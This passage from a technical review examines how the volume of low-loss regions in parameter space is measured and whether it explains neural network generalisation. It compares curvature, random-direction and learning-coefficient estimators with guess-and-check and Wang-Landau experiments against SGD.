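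The formula divides by zero when any eigenvalue is zero. Degenerate networks have many such eigenvalues, so Lau and colleagues call the logarithm of the determinant ill-defined for neural networks. A common fix adds a small constant to every eigenvalue, but the estimated volume then depends on the constant. With 1,000 flat directions, making the constant ten times smaller multiplies the volume by 10^500. The full Hessian also takes a lot of computation and memory. For the CIFAR-10 network with 269,722 parameters, it has about 73 billion entries.

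### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes a more basic problem with curvature. The problem appears even in a small two-layer network. Suppose the network computes *f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · max(0, *w*₁*x*) and is trained with squared error on the single input 1 with label 1. For positive weights, the loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)², so every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 is a solution.

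Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying *w*₁ by α and dividing *w*₂ by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so the original and rescaled networks generalise equally well. But the trace of the Hessian at a solution is 2(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1), about 200 at (10, 0.1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01).

Worst-case sharpness has the same defect. The loss rises to about 0.02 at most within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1), but to about 1 within the same distance of (0.1, 10), because that region includes *w*₁ = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input.

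Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. They found no similar counterexample for a variant of worst-case sharpness restricted to a random subspace.

Plain volume has the opposite problem, because it can be equally large for every minimum. In the two-weight example, the region with loss below ε is a band around the curve *w*₁*w*₂ = 1. The part of the band between *w*₁ = *a* and *w*₁ = *b* has area 2√ε · ln(*b*/*a*), which grows without limit as *b* increases. Dinh and colleagues proved more generally that in networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the connected low-loss region around any minimum has infinite volume unless all the weights in one of the layers are zero. The volume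 of the whole region therefore can't rank solutions.

The argument applies to any invertible change of parameters, not just rescaling. Such a change gives the same functions a different geometry, so flatness is defined only relative to a choice of coordinates. This is a serious problem for the claim that flat solutions generalise better, because generalisation does not depend on coordinates. It is less serious for the claim that basin size predicts where training ends, because SGD and the initialisation distribution also depend on the coordinates.

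Several later measures avoid the objection that rescaling a network's weights can change its measured basin size without changing the function it computes. The LLC is one, because a smooth change of coordinates doesn't change the exponent. Another is the probability that random weights compute a given function, which counts every rescaled copy and so doesn't depend on which one training found. Some curvature measures are also designed to be stable under rescaling. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one.

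### Measuring distances in random directions

Huang and colleagues estimated volume without assuming a quadratic bowl. Their method starts at the trained weights and picks a random direction *u*. It moves along that direction until the loss crosses the threshold, and records the distance *r*(*u*). After many directions, it averages the *N*th powers of the distances:

$$V = V_N \cdot \mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^N\big]$$

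The method needs only forward passes, which evaluate the network without computing gradients. Fan and colleagues used 500 directions for each measurement, which took 50,000 forward passes over the dataset.

The formula gives the local volume, which covers only the part of the region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach without leaving it. This part is called a star domain. In the two-weight example, almost every straight line from (1, 1) soon leaves the curved band, so the measured area is finite. Fan and colleagues accept this restriction and suggest that a local volume may be more meaningful than the full one, which may be infinite.

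The rescaling objection applies only partly to the star domain's volume. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α is a linear map, so it keeps straight lines straight and multiplies the volume by α^(*N*₁−*N*₂), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of weights in the layers. The volume stays the same if the layers are of equal size, but if the first has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by about 10^301. Fan and colleagues reduce this dependence by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights it changes.

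The method's main failure comes from the number of dimensions. Take an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, where half of the half-widths are 1 and half are 10. Its volume is the product of the half-widths, 10^500, times that of the unit ball. For a direction with components *u*ᵢ, the distance to the edge satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}$$

where *R*ᵢ is the half-width along axis *i*. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has about half of its squared length in the short axes and half in the long ones. The sum is then about ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.01 = 0.505, which gives *r* ≈ 1.41 and *r*^1,000 ≈ 10^148. A typical sample is therefore about 350 orders of magnitude too small.

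Scherlis and Belrose show that a typical *r*² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which depends mostly on the short axes. The correct volume depends on their geometric mean. For squared half-widths of 1 and 100, the harmonic mean is 1.98 and the geometric mean is 10.

The estimator is still unbiased, because its average over all directions equals the true value. The directions that account for the gap between typical samples and that average point almost entirely along the long axes, where *r* is about 7. A random draw finds one about once in 10^352 attempts, so taking more samples doesn't help. The scatter doesn't reveal the problem either, because individual samples typically vary by only about ten orders of magnitude around 10^148.

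The error can reverse a comparison. For a ball of radius 1.5 in 1,000 dimensions, every sample gives the exact answer, 10^176 times the volume of the unit ball. The method would therefore estimate that the ball is 28 orders of magnitude larger than the ellipsoid, when the ellipsoid is actually 324 orders of magnitude larger than the ball. Fan and colleagues argue that numerical errors do not matter when basins differ by more than the errors, and they found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500. But this agreement is weak evidence, because both samples can miss the same rare directions. The comparison is safer when the two basins have a similar spread of long and short axes.

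Large errors are likely to be underestimates. Markov's inequality, a standard bound for random quantities that are never negative, limits the chance of overestimating the volume by *m* orders of magnitude to 10^(−*m*). Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the estimate as a high-confidence lower bound.

### Three repairs

Scherlis and Belrose reduced the shortfall by preconditioning: they sampled flat directions more often and corrected for this bias. They multiply each random unit vector *u* by a matrix *P* with determinant 1 to get *v* = *Pu*, measure the distance *r* along *v*, and average (*r*/|*v*|)^*N* instead of *r*^*N*. This is the original method in stretched coordinates, where a good *P* makes the region rounder. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal *P* multiplies the long axes by √10 and the short ones by 1/√10. The region is then a ball of radius √10 in the new coordinates, so every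 sample gives exactly 10^500.

Nobody knows the ideal preconditioning matrix for a real network, but large overestimates are so improbable that the matrix giving the largest volume is almost certainly the most accurate. Scherlis and Belrose compared several matrices on a network with 4,810 parameters. They were surprised that the full Hessian hardly improved on plain sampling, but its diagonal alone worked much better. For large networks, they used the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. They also report the estimate without a preconditioner, because an elaborate one might suit one network better than another and distort the comparison.

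The second repair replaces plain volume with probability under the Gaussian initialisation distribution. Some pixels are blank in every image of the handwritten-digit set used for measurement, so the weights attached to those pixels have no effect and the plain volume is infinite. The Gaussian probability is at most 1. The method integrates the Gaussian density along each ray, weighted by *r*^(*N*−1), instead of taking *r*^*N*. The result depends on how far the trained weights lie from the centre of the distribution, so two rescaled copies of a network can differ in local volume.

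A basin can also be defined by KL divergence from the trained network instead of by training loss. KL divergence is zero at the trained weights by definition, so this method works at any point in training, even where the loss is still falling. If the networks are compared on inputs outside the training set, the basin also excludes weight changes that still fit the training data but alter the network's behaviour elsewhere.

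Although SGD responds to the loss, Scherlis and Belrose argue that KL regions are a good proxy for loss regions because the Hessians of the KL divergence and the loss are closely related. This argument is weaker for degenerate solutions, where much of what determines volume is not captured by the Hessian.

They applied these repairs to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated that random weights from its initialisation distribution would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model with probability

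$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^{8}}}$$

A probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 is roughly that of correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row, and comes to nearly 12 factors of ten per parameter. Changing the exponent by 0.1% changes the volume by 360,000 orders of magnitude, so even a small relative error in the exponent can hide an enormous difference in volume.

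Nobody knows how far the estimate is from the true volume, and its dependence on the threshold ε is some reason for concern. For Pythia 31M, the estimated volume grows roughly as ε^(*N*/2), as it would without any degeneracy, but LLC estimates for neural networks are far below *N*/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises either because KL divergence is less degenerate than training loss or because the Gaussian measure cuts off the flat directions.

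The sampling method could also produce this pattern. Even if half of all directions had no effect on the KL divergence, it would still grow quadratically along a typical random ray. The distance *r* would then grow as √ε, and *r*^*N* as ε^(*N*/2), however the true volume scaled. Preconditioning helps only to the extent that it finds the directions that have no effect. The observed exponent is therefore weak evidence that KL regions lack degeneracy.

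### Estimating the learning coefficient

The LLC, the exponent λ that describes how fast volume shrinks with the loss threshold, requires a different method. Let *K* be a setting's loss minus the loss at the minimum, and suppose the volume of settings with *K* below a threshold ε grows as ε^λ. If settings are sampled with probability proportional to exp(−*tK*), where a larger *t* favours low loss more strongly, then *K* follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/*t*. Multiplying the average *K* by *t* therefore gives λ.

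Lau and colleagues turned this relation into an estimator for a trained network *w**:

$$\hat\lambda = t\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big), \qquad t = \frac{n}{\log n}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. For a dataset of 60,000 images, *t* is about 5,450. An LLC of 1,000, roughly what they found for a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters, then corresponds to an average rise in loss of about 0.18. The estimate therefore reflects the landscape at that level, far above the limit of zero excess loss that defines the LLC.

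To draw the settings *w*, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[-t\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta$$

where η is the step size. The gradient term pulls towards lower loss on a random batch of examples, the term with γ pulls back towards the trained network, and the noise keeps the weights moving. The method discards the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and averages the loss over the rest. A step costs about as much as a training step. Lau and colleagues took 10,000 to 50,000 steps per estimate in their main test.

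Estimates of the learning coefficient were tested on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row without any nonlinearity. A theorem that Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the exact learning coefficients of these networks, and the estimates matched them for networks with up to 100 million parameters. This is strong evidence that the method can handle high dimensions, but it does not establish accuracy for nonlinear networks, where exact values are rarely available. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for polynomials with two parameters. For an image classifier, Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates made with the same sampler settings.

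The estimate depends heavily on these settings. If η is too small, the sampler doesn't explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If η is too large, the sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the run fails. A small γ lets the weights drift into a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative, while a large γ can outweigh the effect of the loss's shape on the estimate.

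Rescaling leaves the LLC unchanged but makes it harder to estimate. A rescaled network's loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, so plain SGLD has to take impractically small steps. Lau and colleagues got stable estimates across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only after setting different step sizes for different layers by hand.

There is little theory on when SGLD works. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The loss of a deep linear network with *M* layers is a polynomial of degree 2*M*, so networks with two or more layers break that limit. Related results show that the simplest such samplers can diverge. SGLD's accuracy near a solution has therefore been observed but not explained. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks,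 and the most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that SGLD-based estimates probably keep a bias that depends on the step size, and lists the size of that bias as an open problem.

Mid-training measurements are harder to interpret because the network isn't at a minimum, so its own loss is no longer the right baseline. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) studies a method that needs no baseline. The gamma distribution has variance λ/*t*², so multiplying the variance of the loss by *t*² also gives λ.

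However, estimating the loss from small batches inflates that variance. Cai corrected for this by evaluating each setting several times and subtracting the variation between those evaluations. At one point in training a digit classifier, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

Even the corrected number may not be an LLC. Cai calculated what two methods give on a slope with no curvature, where the gradient has length *g* and the pull towards the trained network confines the sampler to a width *h*. The estimator of Lau and colleagues gives −*t*²*h*²*g*², and the variance method gives +*t*²*h*²*g*². Both depend on the slope and on a width the researcher chose, so either estimate could change during training just because the slope changed.

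### Counting networks by performance

All the methods so far start from one trained network. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which Wang and Landau introduced in physics in 2001, instead estimates the density of states, which is how much of parameter space has each level of performance, across all basins together. It is easiest to apply when every weight is either −1 or +1, because the networks are then countable, though there are still too many to check one by one. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that a network with 100 such weights has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, which would take more than 10^13 years to check at one per nanosecond.

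An ordinary random walk has the same problem, since it spends nearly all its time at the most common levels of performance. The Wang-Landau algorithm drives the walk away from common levels while it learns which levels are common. In the version that Pakman and colleagues used, *g*(*A*, *Q*) is the estimated number of networks with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. The algorithm works as follows:

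1. Set *g* to 1 for every combination of accuracies, start an empty tally of visits, and set a factor *f* to *e* (about 2.718).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the accuracies of the resulting network.
3. Accept the change with probability *g*(old)/*g*(new), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. If *g* is a million times larger for the new combination, the walk moves there only once in a million tries.
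4. Multiply *g* by *f* for the combination where the walk now is, even if it did not move, and add one visit to the tally.
5. When the least-visited combination has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, clear the tally, replace *f* by its square root, and continue.
6. Stop when *f* is very close to 1. Pakman and colleagues stopped once its logarithm had fallen to 2⁻¹⁷.

If *g* is too low for some combination, the walk goes there too often, and step 4 raises *g* for that combination. The visits even out only when *g* is proportional to the true number of networks with each combination. Shrinking *f* then makes the corrections finer.

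The algorithm gives only proportions. Mele and colleagues covered every possible number of training errors, so they could scale the total to 2^*N*, the number of networks with *N* binary weights. Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a range of ten percentage points, so their results show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data, but not how rare such networks are overall.

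Computing time is the main limit. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. With 300 or 600 training images and networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, a run still took between 274 and 645 hours, because every proposed flip requires testing the network on thousands of images. An even tally shows that the walk has visited every combination of accuracies, but it may still have missed whole regions of parameter space within a combination.

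The last column of the table lists the changes of coordinates that leave the exact quantity the same. The estimates can be less stable.

| Instrument | What it measures | Scale | Stable under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue | Curvature at one solution | Infinitely small steps | Rotations |
| Worst-case sharpness | Largest rise in loss nearby | A chosen radius | Rotations |
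| Hessian determinant | Volume of a quadratic bowl | A chosen loss threshold, extrapolated from the minimum | Changes that preserve volume |
| Random directions, plain volume | Region that straight lines can reach | A chosen loss or KL threshold | Linear changes that preserve volume |
| Random directions, Gaussian measure | Probability of that region at initialisation | A chosen loss or KL threshold | Linear changes applied to the initialisation distribution as well |
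| LLC | Rate at which volume shrinks | Zero excess loss in theory, a finite level in practice | Any smooth, invertible change |
| Wang-Landau, binary weights | Relative number of networks at each performance level | All basins together | Any one-to-one relabelling of the settings |

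## Experiments that find solutions without gradient descent

One way to test the volume hypothesis is to find networks without gradient descent and measure how well they generalise. Guess and check draws random weights until one setting fits every training example, so its chance of finding each kind of solution is proportional to the volume that kind occupies. If volume determines where training ends, these networks should do about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

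If solutions found without gradient descent generalise worse than those found by SGD, SGD must favour some solutions for reasons other than volume. If they generalise equally well, volume is enough to produce good generalisation, although SGD could still be reaching its solutions for another reason. The comparison accounts for the total volume of each kind of solution without having to add up many small basins.

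The number of tries that guess and check needs grows exponentially with the size of the training set. If each guessed network labeled every example at random, fitting 16 two-class examples would take 65,536 tries on average, and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 32 examples would take about 10^32 tries. Researchers have therefore either kept the training set tiny or replaced guessing with an approximation.

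### Comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling

Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly, but checked this only on a small network with seven binary inputs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this assumption on real images. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network fitted all the training images. They then recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images, and counted each of the 2^100 possible labellings as a separate function.

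Guess and check could never fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and this one exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers. Adjusting it to the training data with a formula gives an estimate of how probable each labelling is among random networks that fit the data.

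The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. For the most common labellings, they usually differed by less than a factor of ten, and the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the total probability in both. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Other optimisers, including Adam, gave similar results, as did convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network on film reviews.

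The agreement is less surprising than Mingard and colleagues suggest. They call it remarkable because the average labelling has a probability of only about 10^−30, but any accurate classifier gives nearly all its probability to labellings with few errors. They also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can predict how common a labelling is from the error rate on each image. Two accurate learners that tended to misclassify the same images would therefore agree on the common labellings, even if they were accurate for different reasons.

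Another comparison in the same paper partly addresses this concern. It uses the neural tangent kernel as a learner, which approximates gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. The kernel's test error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. Yet the labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability, while those from the Gaussian process covered 97.7%. Similar accuracy alone therefore does not guarantee a match as close as the Gaussian process's.

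The match between SGD and the Gaussian process broke down when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD's average error was then 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so SGD mostly found functions that random sampling rarely produces. With correct labels, the match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

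Mingard and colleagues explain both results by the size of the differences in volume. Enormous differences outweigh everything else that affects training, but random labels make the differences smaller. This fits Scherlis and Belrose's restricted claim that volume outweighs SGD's own biases. It also means that agreement on clean data may not hold on noisy data.

Training settings mattered even on clean data. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. They regard this as a secondary effect, and distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from that of how tuning improves them. The distinction is useful, but the effect of tuning is not minor, since the larger batch size more than doubled the number of errors.

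The main limitation is that the Gaussian process estimates the volume of these functions in an infinitely wide network. Nobody measured their volume in the parameter space of the network that SGD trained.

### Guess and check on small training sets

Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled actual networks, which limited them to very small training sets. *Loss landscape is all you need*, their set of slides about their 2022 paper, describes the design. They used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network could fit its training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training images did not guarantee good generalisation.

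Once a ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights of each layer before comparing the loss of different networks. They sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss and found that the two methods had similar test accuracy within each bin.

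According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because guess and check mostly finds solutions with higher normalised loss. The normalised loss roughly reflects the margin, which is the distance between the training examples and the boundary between classes. Comparing networks within a bin, where margins are similar, therefore hides any advantage that SGD gains by finding larger margins. The random networks that matched SGD in the lowest bins were also unusual among random networks that fit the training data, so they do not show what volume alone would typically produce.

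Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, with SGD's starting weights. They used each method to fit 2,000 LeNets to the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which makes the starting weights smaller in wider layers, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess and check did not benefit, because the scale of a layer's weights does not affect a ReLU network's classifications.

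Large starting weights effectively stop SGD too early. They produce large outputs, so the loss on an example is almost zero as soon as the network classifies it correctly. If the output for the correct class is 20 higher than the output for the other class, the loss is log(1 + e^(−20)), or about 2 × 10^−9, and the gradient is just as small. SGD then hardly changes the weights, and the decision boundary stays close to the training examples.

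Margins, too, explained only part of SGD's advantage. After one pass through the training data, SGD with a good initialisation had normalised losses similar to those of guess and check, but it was still more accurate within each bin. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guess-and-check networks that already fitted every training image. SGD improved almost all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained with SGD in the usual way. In this setting, then, most of the volume of solutions that fit the training data consists of networks that generalise worse than the ones SGD finds.

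Volume still accounts for much of the networks' ability to generalize. Random networks that fitted just 16 images classified 82.8% of new ones correctly, where chance is 50%. SGD removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors.

The two groups also disagreed about the effect of width. Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks did better under guess and check, which would help explain why very large networks generalise. Peleg and Hein attributed this result to the normalisation, because dividing by the size of the weights has a different effect in narrow and wide networks. When they instead divided by how steeply the output changes with the image, guess and check got worse with width at equal normalised loss. Since the choice of normalisation could reverse the conclusion, they based their main results on plain test accuracy.

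Peleg and Hein found that widening the network improved SGD by that measure but left guess and check almost unchanged. Widening also hardly changed the share of random networks that fitted the training images. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD and not from volume. These results held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10.

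Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with enough data.

### Typical solutions at equal loss

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different kind of sampling. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as energy. With versions of the Wang-Landau algorithm, they estimated the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. They then compared the typical test performance at each training loss with the average for SGD runs that reached the same loss.

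| Task | Training examples | Parameters | Typical solution compared with gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Clearly better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Better, 76% against 68% at a training loss of 0.04 |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Electronic properties of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |
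| Predicting a spiral pattern | 250 | 1,051 to 1,005,001 | Better in narrow networks, equal in the widest |

Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size of SGD, so a badly configured baseline is less likely to explain their results than those of the first guess-and-check experiments. They also checked the digit result with an ordinary simulation of atoms moving at low temperature. Test accuracy slowly rose towards the predicted 76%, even when they counted only moments when the training loss was between 0.040 and 0.041.

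The advantage of typical solutions shrank as networks became wider. In the last task, where the researchers used Adam because SGD did much worse, the advantage disappeared when the hidden layers had 1,000 units. For house prices, it almost disappeared at a width of 100. The 2026 journal version of *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* also reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. Since the digit network had only 362 parameters, the eight-point lead of typical solutions on that task may reflect how poorly SGD trains very narrow networks.

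Although Peleg and Hein reached the opposite conclusion, both studies found that SGD improved relative to random sampling as networks got wider. They differ mainly on which method performed better before the networks were widened.

Part of that difference may come from which solutions each study counted. Guess and check accepts any network with zero training error, however small its margins. Yang and colleagues compared networks at a specific training loss and limited how large each weight could be. With that limit, a network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, so a very low loss requires comparatively large margins. Their typical low-loss solution would then represent only a small, favourable part of what guess and check samples. In the digit task, typical accuracy rose as the training loss fell from about 0.37 to 0.02, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't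 prove it.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Pakman and colleagues offered another explanation, the amount of training data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Pakman and colleagues describe Yang's group as using many. Pakman's group therefore estimated the density of states for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures that also has ten classes.

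Every weight in their networks was either −1 or +1. The base network had 75,958 weights, the deeper one had an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one had about twice as many weights. For random sampling, they reported the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted every training example. Such networks become rare so quickly on either side of this accuracy that one drawn at random would almost certainly score close to it. They compared this accuracy with the results of gradient descent on the whole training set and SGD on small batches, both using BinaryConnect, a method for training networks with binary weights.

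On MNIST with 30 examples, the base network reached 28.5% accuracy with random sampling and 58.7% with gradient descent, a gap of 30.2 percentage points. With 600 examples, it reached 75.0% and 88.5%, a gap of 13.5 points. The table lists the gap for every case.

| Images and network | Gap to gradient descent with 30, 300 and 600 examples | Gap to SGD with 30, 300 and 600 examples |
|---|---|---|
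| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

All twelve gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, four widened by 0.6 to 4.3 points: both gaps for the deeper network on MNIST, and the gaps to SGD for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases may be noise, because the accuracy of the trained networks involved varied by several points. The smallest gap at 600 examples was 5.4 points.

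Percentage points also make the narrowing look more general than it is, because accuracies that are both rising towards 100% must eventually converge. Relative to the number of errors, gradient descent's advantage does not always shrink with more data. As the number of examples increased from 30 to 600, the ratio of errors under random sampling to errors under gradient descent rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, it rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

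The amount of data also cannot fully reconcile the earlier studies. Yang and colleagues used training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples, which overlap in size with those of Pakman and colleagues. Yang's group found that typical solutions were eight points ahead of SGD with 250 digits, while Pakman's group found that they were 6.5 to 14.9 points behind with 300. Pakman's group used digit networks that were at least 200 times larger and had binary weights, and it counted all solutions with zero training error, regardless of their loss. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, and no one has yet varied them one at a time.

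Pakman and colleagues also found a small benefit from width under random sampling in five of six comparisons, of up to 2.4 points, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost none. Pakman and colleagues think such differences depend on the specific networks and datasets.

The comparison is limited evidence about ordinary networks because it uses binary weights. SGD normally moves through parameter space in small steps, which is impossible when each weight has only two values. The gaps therefore depend partly on how well BinaryConnect works around this problem. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate geometric effects that are otherwise hard to observe, not to model modern training directly.

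### Proofs about width and depth

Proofs about simple models can completely separate the effects of width, depth and data, which experiments can't. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues study the recovery of an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others. The model is a product of *d* weight matrices with inner dimension *k*, so *d* is its depth and *k* its width. It generalises if it also predicts measurements unlike those it was trained on.

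Suppose the unknown matrix has two rows, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the training data include every entry except the 4. A learner biased toward low rank will fill in the 4, because the matrix has rank 1 only if the second row is twice the first. In a very wide random product, however, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so the three known entries give no information about the fourth, and guess and check fills it in at random.

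The first theorem turns this into a general statement. Let *A* be the event that the training loss is below a chosen threshold, and *B* the event that the loss on unseen measurements is below another. For Gaussian random weights and a suitable activation function,

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

As the width *k* grows, fitting the training data therefore becomes useless for generalisation. The theorem requires an activation function with σ(−*x*) = −σ(*x*), so it covers linear networks but not ReLU networks. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well for two-layer linear networks, under standard conditions on the measurements. Together, the two results give a case in which gradient descent provably generalises better than guess and check.

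Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others, so after rescaling, the product is close to a matrix of rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, nearly every deep random product that fits the training data generalises, and the probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/*d*. In the example, a product close to rank one that fits the first three entries must have a fourth entry close to 4.

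Alexander and colleagues confirmed both patterns in experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements. Guess and check's performance fell to chance level as width increased, but improved as depth increased. Gradient descent generalised well throughout, though less well with an activation function close to a ReLU.

The theorem on width assumes a fixed training threshold, so it leaves open whether guess and check could recover if the threshold became stricter as the network widened. The theorem on depth covers only linear networks and a target of rank one, which is the kind of matrix that deep random products tend to produce. This may be why the result doesn't hold in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, where depth made guess and check worse.

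The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, which covers labels that a much smaller network could have produced, gives more support to volume as an explanation. In the earlier example, the network has 1,000 hidden units, but one with three could have produced the labels. With 80,000 training examples, networks that are wrong on at least 10% of inputs make up less than 10^−56 of the volume that fits the training data. This holds for all but a similarly tiny fraction of possible training sets.

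Their results for deeper networks show how this guarantee depends on width. If a network has 1,000 units in every layer, and a network with 30 units per layer could produce the labels, then a random large network must match or zero about 30,000 of the million weights in a layer to reproduce the small one. The number of training examples the bound requires grows in proportion to this count, which doubles when the large network's width doubles.

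In some common architectures, each unit also has its own adjustable multiplier, and setting it to zero switches the unit off. The count then falls to 2,900, and doubling the width raises it only to 4,900. With or without the multipliers, a fixed training set eventually becomes too small for the guarantee as the network widens. The two theorems are therefore compatible, even though one supports volume as an explanation and the other describes its failure.

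The assumption that a small network can label every example correctly is demanding for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated what their bound would require for ResNet18, an image classifier with about 30% error on the large ImageNet dataset. A network with one eighth as many channels per layer, and about 241,000 parameters, would have to label the images perfectly. That seems unlikely when the full-sized network makes so many mistakes, though they point out that such a network could exist even if ordinary training can't find it. They also give a bound for small networks that make some errors, but the number of examples it requires grows with the inverse square of the target error instead of the inverse.

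### Large trained models

Nobody has sampled a large modern network this way, and doing so looks infeasible. Pakman and colleagues needed weeks of computation for 600 images, and random weights would almost never match even a language model as small as Pythia 31M. Many different networks might perform as well as that model, which would raise the chance of finding a good solution, but not enough to make guessing practical.

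Extrapolating from small experiments could overstate or understate SGD's advantage in large models. At 10,000 images, Mingard and colleagues found no overall advantage for SGD over their Gaussian process, which suggests that the gaps in the binary networks might close with scale. But that comparison relied on infinite width, and the result did not hold once a fifth of the labels were random. Large models train on data with much noise and ambiguity, so the result with random labels may be more relevant to them than the one with clean digits.

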